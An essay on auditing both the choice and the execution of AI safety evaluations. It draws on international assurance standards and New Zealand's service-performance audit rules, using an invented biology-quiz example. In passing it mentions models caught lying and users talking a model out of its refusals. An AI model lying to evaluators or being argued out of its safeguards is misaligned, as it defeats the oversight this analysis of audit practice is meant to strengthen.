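# Auditing the Choice of AI Safety Evaluations as Well as Their Execution

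## What an audit of safety evaluations examines

A safety evaluation is a test or study of an AI system that provides evidence about a risk. Researchers usually give the system questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned, and some examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a news report from September 2026, describes how developers test, fix and retest a model before deciding whether to release it. A developer that finds strong hacking skills may make the public version decline certain requests, and one that catches its model lying may disclose this or delay the release.

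A developer also uses the results to support safety claims, which are statements to outsiders that a given risk is absent, below some threshold or under adequate control. These claims depend on decisions that the developer usually makes itself: what to test for, which tests to use and what to count as a pass. It often reports the results in a "system card", a document released with the model that can give little detail on how the developer got them.

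*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit, in the broadest sense, as an independent examination that ends in an opinion. The modern financial audit dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to their investors. Safety audits originated in the dangerous workplaces of the same century.

An auditor can examine both the execution and the choice of safety evaluations. An audit of execution checks whether the developer ran, scored and reported its chosen evaluations as it describes. An audit of choice judges whether the risks, evaluations, scoring rules and thresholds suit the safety claim. A developer that passes an audit of execution can still fail an audit of choice.

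### From a score to a claim

Take an invented case. A developer wants to show that its model cannot help a novice, meaning someone with no training in biology, to make a biological weapon. It gives the model a quiz of 200 biology questions, having decided beforehand that a score of 50 percent or more would be cause for concern. The model gets 62 right, or 31 percent, and the developer announces that novices can get no serious help from it. Written out, the reasoning runs:

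1. The model scored 31 percent on the quiz.
2. Any model able to give a novice serious help would score at least 50 percent on the quiz.
3. Therefore this model cannot give a novice serious help.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An audit of execution covers the first premise. The auditor recounts the answers, reads the logs and confirms that the tested model is the one on sale. Even if all of that checks out, the second premise is still unsupported, because it is an assumption about how quiz scores relate to what a novice could do in a laboratory. A model might be weak on textbook facts but good at working out why an experiment failed.

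The same gap exists outside biology. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said in the same report that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. I see no conflict between these statements, because even the best available evidence can need someone to check how far it applies beyond the test.

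An auditor could examine four choices the developer made in this case: the risks to test, the evaluations to use, the scoring method and the pass threshold. The choice of risks is the easiest to overlook because an untested risk doesn't appear in the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, lists four groups of risk that such audits should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, failures of information security such as theft of the model, and harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. The quiz tests only a small part of the first group. This is a serious problem if the developer claims that the model is safe, but not if it claims only that novices cannot get help with biological weapons. According to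 the paper, companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, which describe who could cause a harm and by what steps. Without a threat model, outsiders have little to compare the choice of risks with.

The main issue in choosing an evaluation is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Elicitation also matters. This is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. If the model takes a quiz without a search tool, its score may understate how much it could help someone who lets it search.

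How the developer scores an evaluation can decide the result. Suppose the model answered 62 of the 200 questions correctly and refused to answer 80. If the developer counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 62 out of 200, or 31 percent. If it leaves refusals out, the score is 62 out of 120, or about 52 percent, which is above the threshold. Both calculations are correct, but counting refusals as wrong answers suits the claim only if refusing is as good as being unable to answer, which isn't true if a determined user can talk the model out of refusing.

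Someone has to explain why the threshold is 50 percent and not 30. When it was set also matters, because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the score can always pass. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the testers fix the questions, metrics and success criteria before they know any results. An auditor can confirm from records that the developer did this, but must judge separately whether the threshold is in the right place.

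The boundary between execution and choice also depends on how much the developer has put in writing. If the developer promises in its published policy to test with search tools but runs the quiz without them, an auditor can find this failure of execution by comparing the logs with the policy. If the policy doesn't mention search tools, the same omission is a choice. A developer with vague policies therefore has fewer ways to fail an audit of execution.

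### The parties and the elements

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards that national audit rules draw on. In its framework explaining those standards, the board describes an assurance engagement as work in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion about how a subject was measured against criteria (IAASB, 2021). The purpose is to increase the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject.

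An audit involves at least three parties. The responsible party is the developer, which makes the safety claim, and the practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are those who rely on the auditor's report, such as customers, investors, insurers or regulators. The developer may be one of the intended users but cannot be the only one.

To judge a developer's choice of evaluations, auditors need to know who will use the audit. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) warns in *three party relationship* that without a reasonably definable group of users, the practitioner may be unable to determine whether the criteria are suitable. A hospital concerned about wrong drug doses and a government concerned about pathogens would need different evaluations. Auditors working "for the public" have to settle whose decisions the audit is meant to inform before anyone can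 say that the developer tested the right things.

Besides the parties, an engagement has a subject, criteria, evidence and a written report with a conclusion. In the quiz case:

- The subject is the model's ability to help a novice make a weapon.
- The criteria are the quiz, the marking rule and the 50 percent line.
- The evidence includes the transcripts, the logs and anything the auditor learns from its own tests.
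- The conclusion is the auditor's opinion on the claim. Under reasonable assurance, the more demanding level, it is a positive opinion. Under limited assurance the auditor reports only whether anything came up to suggest a material error.

The framework uses customer satisfaction to show how criteria shape a result. One company might measure it by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. These measures can give different results. IAASB requires the practitioner to determine whether the company's criteria are suitable (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable) as part of the engagement. In principle, then, auditing the choice of criteria is an ordinary part of assurance work.

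Financial auditors usually have little work to do in judging whether their criteria are suitable. Recognized bodies set the accounting standards, and the framework presumes that these are suitable if they are relevant to users' needs and nothing indicates otherwise. Safety auditing has often relied on existing standards too. Mökander quotes a definition in which safety auditors compare what a business does with what it says it does and with what the law requires. Both comparisons assume that somebody has already written the standard. Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of auditing criteria exists for frontier AI. The auditor of a safety claim may therefore have to judge suitability from scratch, often for a test that the developer designed for its own use.

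If an auditor finds the criteria unsuitable, the framework allows the parties to select or develop better ones. The auditor can also accept a narrower engagement that covers only the aspect of the subject the criteria fit, and the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. In the quiz case, the auditor might give an opinion on the model's recall of textbook biology and state that the opinion does not extend to the model's ability to help novices. That report would be honest but much less useful to a developer that wanted support for the larger claim.

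### Evaluators and auditors

An evaluator tests a model and reports the result, for example that it answered 62 of 200 questions correctly, while an auditor concludes whether the evidence supports a claim, in this case that the model cannot help a novice. Brundage and colleagues similarly use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a system or its developer, and "audit" for a systematic examination that provides assurance that stated information is accurate or that a company meets applicable standards. An audit may include evaluations, but a set of evaluations is not an audit unless someone takes responsibility for a conclusion.

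A recent case shows why it helps to separate evaluating a model from auditing the evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biology capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model before its public release. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed, NPR reports, that it reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four business days. An evaluator can do careful work in that time and be open about the limits, but an auditor would also have to decide whether the reduced scope still supports whatever OpenAI claims about biological risk.

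Accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner performs checks agreed with the client in advance and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. Readers must decide whether those were the right checks. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides which procedures to carry out and may have to add more if surprising information turns up.

One organization can be both evaluator and auditor. IAASB distinguishes an attestation engagement, in which someone else does the measuring and the practitioner concludes on the result, from a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does both. The auditor evaluates the developer's judgment in selecting criteria in an attestation engagement, but may select the criteria in a direct one. Brundage and colleagues lean toward direct engagements, since they want auditors to be free to define metrics and criteria for success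 rather than validate approaches the company has already picked. The auditor then makes choices that somebody else should check. They propose that auditors document their methods and reasoning well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the approach, which seems necessary whether the developer or the auditor chooses the criteria.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

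According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Within a year, the largest American developers had promised some form of it. On September 12, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Days later, Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", wording that does not distinguish auditing from evaluation.

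The accord mostly describes execution. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the outsider is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems are functioning as intended, presumably by the company itself, and the accord specifies no single testing methodology. Reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. ICAEW's *The five elements* accepts a board as a user separate from management, so an audit could meet the three-party rule even if nobody outside the company reads the report. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls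 being audited.

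## How assurance standards decide whether criteria are suitable

An auditor who has to judge a developer's own test can follow an existing procedure. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, which means financial figures about past events, drawn mainly from an organization's accounts. The board's examples of what it covers include sustainability reports, statements that a business complied with a law, and assessments of value for money. Practitioners who aren't accountants may claim to follow the standard if they are competent and meet ethics and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

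### Before and after the auditor accepts the work

Under ISAE 3000 the practitioner judges the criteria twice, first before accepting the work, on the basis of preliminary knowledge and talks with the client. At this stage the practitioner must determine whether the subject can be measured consistently, whether the criteria are suitable, whether the users will have access to them, whether the evidence is likely to be obtainable, and whether the engagement has a rational purpose. If one of these conditions is missing and the client can't fix it, the practitioner must turn the work down as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. If they accept it for that reason, the report must not claim to follow the standard.

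The auditor judges the criteria again while planning the work, when more information is available. Suppose an auditor agrees to examine the claim about novices and biological weapons after reading only a description of the developer's quiz, then finds that a third of the questions are about botany. IAASB requires the auditor to raise the problem with the developer, decide whether it can be resolved, and consider withdrawing if the criteria are unsuitable. An auditor who continues with unsuitable criteria cannot give an unqualified conclusion. The auditor must instead issue a qualified conclusion, which accepts the developer's information except for a stated problem; an adverse conclusion, which rejects it; or a disclaimer, which gives no conclusion. If the criteria produce biased information and the bias is both material and pervasive, the conclusion should be adverse.

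The more obviously unsuitable a test is, the less likely it is to be criticized in an audit report. An auditor who sees at the start that a test is unsuitable declines the job and writes no report. ISAE 3000 does not require the auditor to tell the public why, and confidentiality is a basic principle of the accountants' code of ethics. An auditor who notices the problem only after accepting the job, and carries on, has to describe it in the report.

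### The five characteristics applied to AI evaluations

Suitable criteria have five characteristics, and IAASB defines most of them by the information that the criteria produce.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether nurses may use a model to work out drug doses. A test built from the hospital's own prescriptions would be relevant if it counted the doses wrong enough to harm a patient. The model's score on a medical licensing exam would not be relevant, because it would not show how often a nurse would get a dangerous answer.

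Criteria are complete when the resulting information omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. A set of tests covering planning, practical technique and fixing failed experiments might meet this standard for the claim about novices, but the quiz alone would not, because it covers only textbook knowledge. Complete criteria also include rules about presentation where relevant. If the rules required the developer to report refusals separately, the quiz result would read 62 right, 58 wrong and 80 refused, and readers could see a problem they could not see from "31 percent" alone.

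Reliability means that different practitioners who use the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. The quiz easily meets this requirement if it comes with an answer key and fixed settings for the model. A test in which graders decide whether long answers give "a worrying amount of help" would not meet it without a detailed marking guide, because one team might flag a tenth of the answers and another half. The IAASB states that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

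Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. A developer that draws its 200 questions at random from a larger pool and fixes the threshold beforehand would have a good case that its criteria are neutral. If it first removed the questions that an earlier version of the model answered best, the quiz would not be neutral. Each remaining question could still be fair, so the auditor would have to see the original pool and the record of what the developer removed.

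Finally, users must be able to understand the information. They can make sense of a score of 31 percent if the developer also reports how untrained people and working biologists did on the same questions. They couldn't make sense of a "biosafety index" of 0.42 if the developer combined eleven tests by an unexplained formula and didn't say whether a higher number was better.

These characteristics can conflict. The quiz is very reliable but not very relevant. A government would learn far more about what novices can do from a trial in which untrained volunteers attempted laboratory tasks, some with the model and some without. But the trial would be harder to repeat, since another team would recruit different volunteers and might well get a different result. The IAASB leaves the relative importance of each characteristic to the practitioner's professional judgment, so one auditor could prefer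 the quiz and another the trial, and both would be following the standard.

The users must also have access to the criteria, but publishing the biology questions might help someone with bad intentions, and a developer could train its next model on the answers. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that only the intended users can see, as long as the report alerts readers to this. A government agency could therefore receive the questions in confidence. If the intended users include the general public, the developer might publish the marking rule, the threshold and a description of the questions, and the auditor would have to decide whether that is enough for people to understand the measurement.

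### Criteria from lawmakers, recognized bodies and companies

How much work the auditor has to do depends partly on who wrote the criteria. In ISAE 3000, the IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable, as it does for accounting standards, if they come from law or regulation or from a recognized expert body that follows a transparent due process. It calls these "established criteria". Its newer standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, says that due process involves deliberating and considering the views of a wide range of stakeholders, according to the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025).

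If a regulator adopted the biology quiz with its 50 percent threshold, an auditor could initially presume it was suitable. That presumption would no longer hold if, for instance, a careful trial found that models scoring 40 percent gave novices serious help.

Both standards list criteria published in scholarly journals, criteria that a group developed without due process, and criteria sold commercially, but the presumption of suitability covers none of them. An AI benchmark from a research paper is therefore not presumed suitable, even if many developers use it. The auditor may still find it suitable, but has to check.

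IAASB looks more closely at criteria that a company designs for a particular engagement. It treats them as unsuitable if they lead to information, or to an audit report, that misleads the intended users. It also considers it desirable that the intended users or the engaging party acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. This is a weak safeguard when the developer hires the auditor, because the developer is then the engaging party and would be vouching for its own test. An acknowledgment from a regulator or a large customer would be a stronger safeguard, and IAASB says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped select the criteria.

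According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISSA 5000, the practitioner may need to evaluate suitability more extensively, and to consider management bias, when a company writes its own criteria or selects them from several frameworks. By analogy, a developer that assembles a test suite from five public benchmarks would still face scrutiny over its selection, even though it wrote none of them.

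When criteria are designed for a specific purpose, the audit report has to warn readers that the information may not be suitable for other purposes. For example, a regulator might want a narrow test related to a particular rule, and the developer might then quote the result in its advertising.

### Levels of assurance and agreed-upon procedures

Under IAASB standards, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. A developer therefore cannot get a weak test accepted by choosing a less demanding audit.

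The two levels differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. The risk almost never reaches zero, partly because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. In the quiz case, the auditor might ask staff how they marked the answers, look for odd patterns in the scores and re-mark a few transcripts. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also look into the controls over the marking and check many more transcripts.

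Limited assurance covers a wide range. At minimum, it must raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and at most it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Users generally need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would hurt them more, and the IAASB accepts that in some cases only reasonable assurance is meaningful. A claim about biological weapons seems to be one of those cases. A client can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through just because the evidence turned out to be unavailable.

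Agreed-upon procedures let a firm avoid judging whether criteria are suitable. The board has a separate standard for them, ISRS 4400 (Revised), and ISAE 3000 excludes them from its scope, so its conditions about criteria don't apply. A developer and an accounting firm might agree that the firm will recount the correct answers, confirm which version of the model was given the quiz, and compare the date of the threshold with the date of the score. The firm then reports that there were 62 correct answers, that the version matches the one on sale, and that the developer recorded the threshold a week before the test. All three findings can be true even if no one at the firm has formed a view on whether the quiz provides any evidence about weapons.

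This arrangement makes sense when the reader is expert enough to decide which facts matter, such as a specialist regulator. It can also help a company that isn't ready for an audit. Where an organization's records are too poor to support a clean conclusion, the ISSA 5000 text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants mentions agreed-upon procedures or consulting as possible preparation for assurance in a later period, but cautions that such work can threaten the practitioner's independence in the later engagement. The danger for AI is that a developer could present such a report as an audit of its safety to a public that neither chose the checks nor has the knowledge to assess them.

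### How a company selects its topics and measures

Well-designed tests can still give a false picture if the company reports only the subjects on which it does well. In a brief passage of ISAE 3000, the IAASB suggests that when a company wants assurance on a few programs with good environmental results, the practitioner consider whether the company isn't reporting more significant programs with worse results.

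The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) goes further, though it is not binding. It deals with extended external reporting, which covers reports that go beyond the financial statements, including reports on public services. The guidance warns that management has more opportunity for bias in selecting or developing criteria, because the available frameworks vary so much and companies often use criteria of their own. One chapter covers how the company chose its topics. The practitioner considers how the company identified the report's purpose and intended users, then looks at the selection of topics, including whether they work as a collection. A separate chapter covers whether the criteria are suitable, including how the company developed them and whether they have changed over time.

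An AI auditor could follow the same order. If a developer says that its system card is for hospitals, the auditor would first ask how the developer established what hospitals need, then whether the chosen risks match those needs. The evaluations could include an excellent test of drug doses and still omit leaks of patient records.

ISSA 5000 turns much of this into requirements. It applies to sustainability information for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, though practitioners may use it earlier. Its subjects include climate, labor practices and biodiversity, so an audit of a claim about weapons or hacking would more naturally fall under ISAE 3000. It also covers only attestation engagements, so it would not fit an AI audit in which the auditor runs the tests. Its provisions on selection are still a useful model for AI audits.

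Before accepting the work, the practitioner must consider whether the company has a process for identifying what to report. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, it may be difficult to establish that management has a reasonable basis for its information without such a process. An AI developer would need to show how it drew up its list of risks, who decided to drop any, and why. The practitioner must also learn which goals and measures the company uses to assess its performance or set managers' pay. If a research director's bonus depended on a low score in a published safety test, an auditor would want to know that before relying on the director's choice of questions.

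The practitioner then has to determine whether the scope of the assurance is appropriate. Under the standard, a scope may not be appropriate if, for example, it covers information users would see as positive but leaves out the negative, such as missed targets. A developer would closely fit that description if it sought assurance for its biology tests, where the model scored low, but left out its hacking tests, where the model crossed the developer's own threshold. The practitioner must also not agree to change the scope without reasonable justification, which may be lacking if, for example, a subject is removed partway through to avoid a modified conclusion.

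Comparing the public report with the company's own decisions can also expose a poor selection. If managers rely on a piece of information, users may want it too. If nobody inside the company relies on a published figure, the practitioner may ask why the company reports it and whether it picked only information that is easy to audit or flattering. An AI auditor could read the minutes of the meeting at which the developer decided to release its model. If the managers spent the meeting on a failed hacking test and never mentioned the quiz, the developer would need a good reason to feature the quiz in its system card and omit the hacking test. The auditor doesn't need a perfect list of risks to make this check, but it will miss any risk the developer never tested for, because the minutes will contain nothing about it.

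### The evaluation as criterion or as reported information

The standards so far leave open how their terms apply to an AI evaluation. The quiz could be the criterion, in which case the reported information is the score of 31 percent and the pass. Alternatively, the quiz and its score could be information that the developer reports to support its claim, and the criteria would come from a wider framework that sets out what evidence such a claim requires.

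This matters because IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference, including an omission, between the reported information and the appropriate measurement of the subject under the criteria. If the quiz is the criterion and the developer marked it correctly, there is no misstatement, even if the quiz has little to do with weapons. The auditor can object only that the criterion is unsuitable. If the criteria are a wider framework that calls for a test of practical troubleshooting, leaving that test out is an omission and so may be a misstatement.

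| | The quiz is the criterion | The quiz result is reported information |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The questions, marking rule and 50 percent threshold | A framework stating what evidence a claim about novices needs |
| What the developer reports | A score of 31 percent, below the threshold | The claim, the quiz result and any other evidence for it |
| What the auditor must examine | Whether the quiz suits the claim and its users, then whether the developer applied it correctly | Whether the framework is suitable, whether the evidence satisfies it, and whether each result is accurate |
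| A missing test of troubleshooting | A reason to find the criteria incomplete | An omission that may be a misstatement |
| What happens if the quiz is poor | The auditor declines, withdraws or modifies the conclusion | The developer adds better evidence, or the auditor modifies the conclusion if the gap is material |

Both treatments are consistent with ISAE 3000, and the auditor has to judge the choice of test under either. Which one applies depends on whether a wider framework exists. Under ISSA 5000, in the text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, a company may select reporting policies for applying a framework, and the practitioner must evaluate whether those policies are appropriate and consistent with both the framework and the criteria used in the industry. An AI evaluation could have the same role as these policies. The framework would state what a developer must show, and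 the evaluation would be the developer's method of showing it.

When the evaluation is the criterion, the auditor decides much of whether it is suitable before accepting the job, and users see little of the reasoning. Treating the evaluation as reported information has the advantage that the conclusion users read also covers the choice of evaluation. But this approach needs a framework, and Brundage and colleagues found no sufficiently detailed one for frontier AI, so auditors who start now will mostly have to treat the developer's evaluations as criteria. New Zealand's auditors face a similar problem with public bodies that choose their own performance measures.

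If a developer offers its own safety policy as the missing framework, the auditor has to ask the same questions about the policy as about the quiz, because the policy is a set of criteria the company wrote. Suppose the policy says that the company will test biology knowledge before each release and hold back any model that scores above 50 percent. The quiz fully satisfies that policy, but the auditor still has to decide whether a test of biology knowledge is enough.

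### Whether auditors need criteria specific to AI

There is a good case that the existing standards need only added content about AI. The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000 for almost any subject and expects the practitioner to supply the subject knowledge. The partner in charge must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion, and may bring in experts after evaluating their competence and objectivity. Uncertainty about the future doesn't necessarily prevent assurance either. Under ISSA 5000, a practitioner can't determine whether a forecast will come true, but can examine whether its assumptions give the company a reasonable basis for it. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the standard as usable by all assurance practitioners, with any suitable reporting framework. On this view, AI specialists should specify which steps of an attack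 to test and how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. Auditors could then apply ISAE 3000 as it stands.

Requiring criteria to be "suitable" does little to constrain auditors until someone specifies what makes a safety evaluation suitable. Suppose one auditor accepts a biology quiz because a government would find general biology knowledge informative, and another rejects it because it doesn't test troubleshooting. Each must keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand the significant judgments. A reviewer could see how both auditors reasoned, but would have no agreed minimum by which to call either of them wrong. IAASB warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". That applies equally to an auditor's conclusion that a test is suitable. A developer refused by the second auditor can go to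 the first, and the refusal may stay confidential.

The reply seems right about close cases, where reasonable specialists disagree about how many steps to test or where to put the threshold. It is less convincing about bad cases, because an auditor using only ISAE 3000 can still reject a quiz from which the developer removed the strongest evidence against itself, a marking rule that no two graders apply alike, or a report that conceals 80 refusals.

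Official AI criteria would also bring a risk. If a recognized body adopted the 200-question quiz after due process, auditors could presume that it was suitable until something indicated otherwise, so they would have less reason to question it than if the developer had written it.

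## How New Zealand auditors judge the choice of performance measures

Public bodies and charities in New Zealand report on their services as well as their finances, and auditors have to decide whether these organizations measured the right things. The External Reporting Board (XRB), which sets the country's accounting and auditing standards, gives the rules in *NZ AS 1 (Revised) The Audit of Service Performance Information* (2023). Service performance information describes why an organization exists, what it intends to achieve, and what it did and achieved during the year. The auditor examines this information together with the accounts and gives reasonable assurance.

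The board issued this standard in July 2023 and made it mandatory for periods beginning on or after January 1, 2024. A new edition, XRB's *New Zealand Auditing Standard 1, The Audit of Service Performance Information* (2026), replaces it for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The changes follow from new standards on fraud and on whether an organization can keep operating, and the main requirements on the choice of measures are the same.

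XRB's *The Audit of Service Performance Information* (2017), a consultation on the first draft of the new rules, explains that New Zealand law treats service performance as part of an organization's financial statements wherever a reporting standard requires it. An organization legally required to have its statements audited therefore can't leave its service performance out of the audit. The board considered putting the new rules under ISAE 3000, but that standard doesn't specifically cover service performance, and the board wanted one auditor to examine both the finances and the services. It could also draw on the experience of public sector auditors, who had done this work for many years.

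### Two steps and a glass of water

XRB suggests two steps. The auditor first assesses whether three things are "appropriate and meaningful": the aspects of performance that the organization chose to report, the measures it used for them, and the method behind each measure. The auditor then assesses whether the reported results fairly reflect what happened.

The board illustrates the first step with drinking water. The aspect of performance is the provision of safe drinking water, and the measure is a statement that 100 percent of the water supplied was safe. The method is the set of criteria that defines "safe", which could be the national Drinking Water Standards or the supplier's own.

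A supplier can get any of these wrong. Suppose a town council runs the water network. It could report how quickly its call center answers the phone but nothing about the water, which would be a poor choice of aspect. It could report on water safety but measure it by the number of pipes inspected, which doesn't show whether the water was safe. Or it could report the percentage of safe water but take every sample at the treatment plant, and miss anything that gets in through a cracked pipe on the way to people's homes. In each case, all the council's figures could be correct, and an auditor who took only the second step would find nothing wrong.

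XRB's *Basis for Conclusions NZ AS 1 (Revised)* (2023), which gives the board's reasons for the revision, describes the three layers as a guide for thinking about each measure. The auditor considers whether the aspect is significant to users or only a minor part of what the organization does. The method is sometimes obvious from the measure, as with a number of hours, but even a measure of time can be unclear. In XRB's example, the response time to an outage could start when someone calls or when a repair worker arrives.

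### The six tests

The board doesn't define "appropriate and meaningful". It requires the auditor to evaluate several things, including whether the information:

1. fairly reflects what the auditor has learned about the organization's performance from the rest of the audit;
2. is likely to meet users' needs, so that they can make an informed assessment;
3. relates to an aspect of performance that contributes significantly to the organization's core purpose, functions or objectives;
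4. is likely to have enough appropriate evidence behind it;
5. allows consistent measurement from period to period;
6. is easy to follow, concise and logical, so that a user can find the main points.

Auditors can apply the first test because they see much more of the organization than its performance report. An auditor who has read a council's minutes and found months of argument about contaminated wells would question a report that covered only the call center. Auditors can also use the accounts. XRB suggests, for example, checking whether a change in spending on fuel matches the number of home visits reported.

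A measure can do well on some tests and badly on others. The council can count pipe inspections exactly from its work orders, and in the same way every year. It would find it much harder to estimate how many people became ill from the water, although residents would probably care more about that. The board warns that an organization may select information because it is easy to obtain or measure, even if it isn't the most relevant. It also accepts that more relevant information may be less precise, in which case the auditor may use different procedures.

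### Management bias in the selection

An organization that picks its own performance measures can pick flattering ones. The XRB treats the need for judgment in selecting or developing measures as a source of risk, because it makes the information more susceptible to management bias. The amount of audit work depends on how much room there is for bias. Measures and methods from external benchmarks or industry guidance may need less work than those the organization developed itself. The auditor may also need to consider bias when the organization could have measured the same thing in several ways.

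The auditor must find out how and why the organization chose its measures. The board also lists things the auditor may consider, such as whether the report includes significant negative aspects as well as positive ones, and whether more relevant information was available and why the organization didn't use it. Complaints and satisfaction surveys may show what users care about. The auditor may also compare the report with the information managers use for their own decisions. Targets need attention too, since they can obscure how the organization performed. For example, a council that sets a target of 80 percent safe water and reaches 85 can report a success while many people are drinking unsafe water.

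The risk of bias is lower if intended users helped select the measures, or if the organization agreed them in advance with key stakeholders such as funders. Bias can also enter through the method used to assess a reasonable measure. The board's example is a survey with questions worded to produce a particular result.

### A poor choice as a misstatement

Most people would take a misstatement to be a wrong figure. XRB defines it more broadly, so that a misstatement can arise in three ways:

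- The aspect, measure or method is not appropriate and meaningful.
- The organization omits an aspect or measure that would be appropriate and meaningful.
- The organization measures or evaluates its performance incorrectly.

The board added the explicit wording about omission after commenters on the draft asked for it. XRB agreed with them that completeness is an important part of the assessment. Under this definition, a council that reports its call center's times but leaves out water safety has misstated its performance, even if every number it reports is correct.

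A poor choice of measure affects the audit opinion only if the auditor judges it material, which depends largely on whether it is likely to influence users' decisions. According to XRB, the auditor may tolerate less error where the activity is central to the organization's purpose, where public interest is high, or where the organization gives the information the most prominence. The auditor may also be particularly careful if the organization has barely met a target. Misstatements usually can't be added up, because a delay in minutes and a percentage of water samples, for example, have no common unit. The auditor must still consider them together, since several small ones can create a misleading picture.

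If the problem is material, the auditor must modify the opinion, just as for wrong figures or missing evidence. The standard includes a model report in which the auditor gives an adverse opinion because the measures don't allow an appropriate and meaningful assessment. The auditor also states that better measures would have materially affected the information. In the same report, the auditor gives a clean opinion on the accounts, and must use separate headings to make the difference clear. In another model report, the auditor qualifies the opinion because the organization claimed credit for improvements without evidence of its role in them.

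Readers are therefore more likely to learn of bad measures than under ISAE 3000, where an auditor who notices unsuitable criteria early generally turns the job down. The New Zealand auditor usually audits the accounts as well. The first version of the standard, XRB's *New Zealand Auditing Standard 1 The Audit of Service Performance Information* (2019), states that an auditor who modifies the opinion on performance because the measures are unsuitable doesn't have to withdraw from the whole audit.

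### Measures that the law requires

XRB makes an exception for performance information that a law or regulation requires an organization to present. The auditor does not have to assess whether that information is appropriate and meaningful. If a statute made every council report how many kilometers of pipe it replaced, the auditor would not have to ask whether this helps anyone judge the water supply. The auditor would still have to check that the council complied with the statute and, if the figure was material, that the figure was correct.

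This is presumably because a council can't choose to ignore the law, and its auditor has no authority to overrule the legislature. The exception also seems to cover only the information the law requires, so a council that reported on its pipes but not on safety could still have omitted something the general reporting rules call for.

The 2019 version was a little stricter. XRB then presumed that measures set by law were suitable "in the absence of indications to the contrary", so an auditor who found such an indication had a reason to look further. An AI regulator that prescribed a particular biology quiz would want to keep at least that condition, because under the 2023 exception the auditor could confirm the score without having to consider evidence that the quiz had stopped working.

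### Discussing the measures before the results are in

XRB requires the auditor to discuss with the organization's governing body what the organization intends to report and how to measure it, and to raise any concerns as soon as practicable. Some organizations publish a forecast of their service performance before the year begins. XRB considers feedback on this forecast the best opportunity to influence the choice of measures, since the forecast may largely determine what the organization later reports.

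At that stage, the most relevant of the six tests are users' needs, the link to core purpose, the likely evidence and consistent measurement. The auditor can't yet compare the information with the rest of the year's audit work or judge how clearly the final report presents it. After the year ends, the organization compares its results with the forecast, and the auditor checks that it has clearly explained any changes. The auditor also checks that it has disclosed changes from the previous year's measures, which makes it harder to quietly drop a measure whose results have started to look bad.

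Timing matters because some evidence can't be collected afterward. If an auditor tells the council in December that it should have sampled water at people's taps, the council can start in January, but it can't sample the water people have already drunk.

AI developers have one advantage in that they can usually run another test on the same model. But if the auditor first sees the biology quiz a week before release, asking for a laboratory trial means asking the developer to delay the product. An auditor who reads the test plan before testing begins can raise the same objection with much less disruption to the release.

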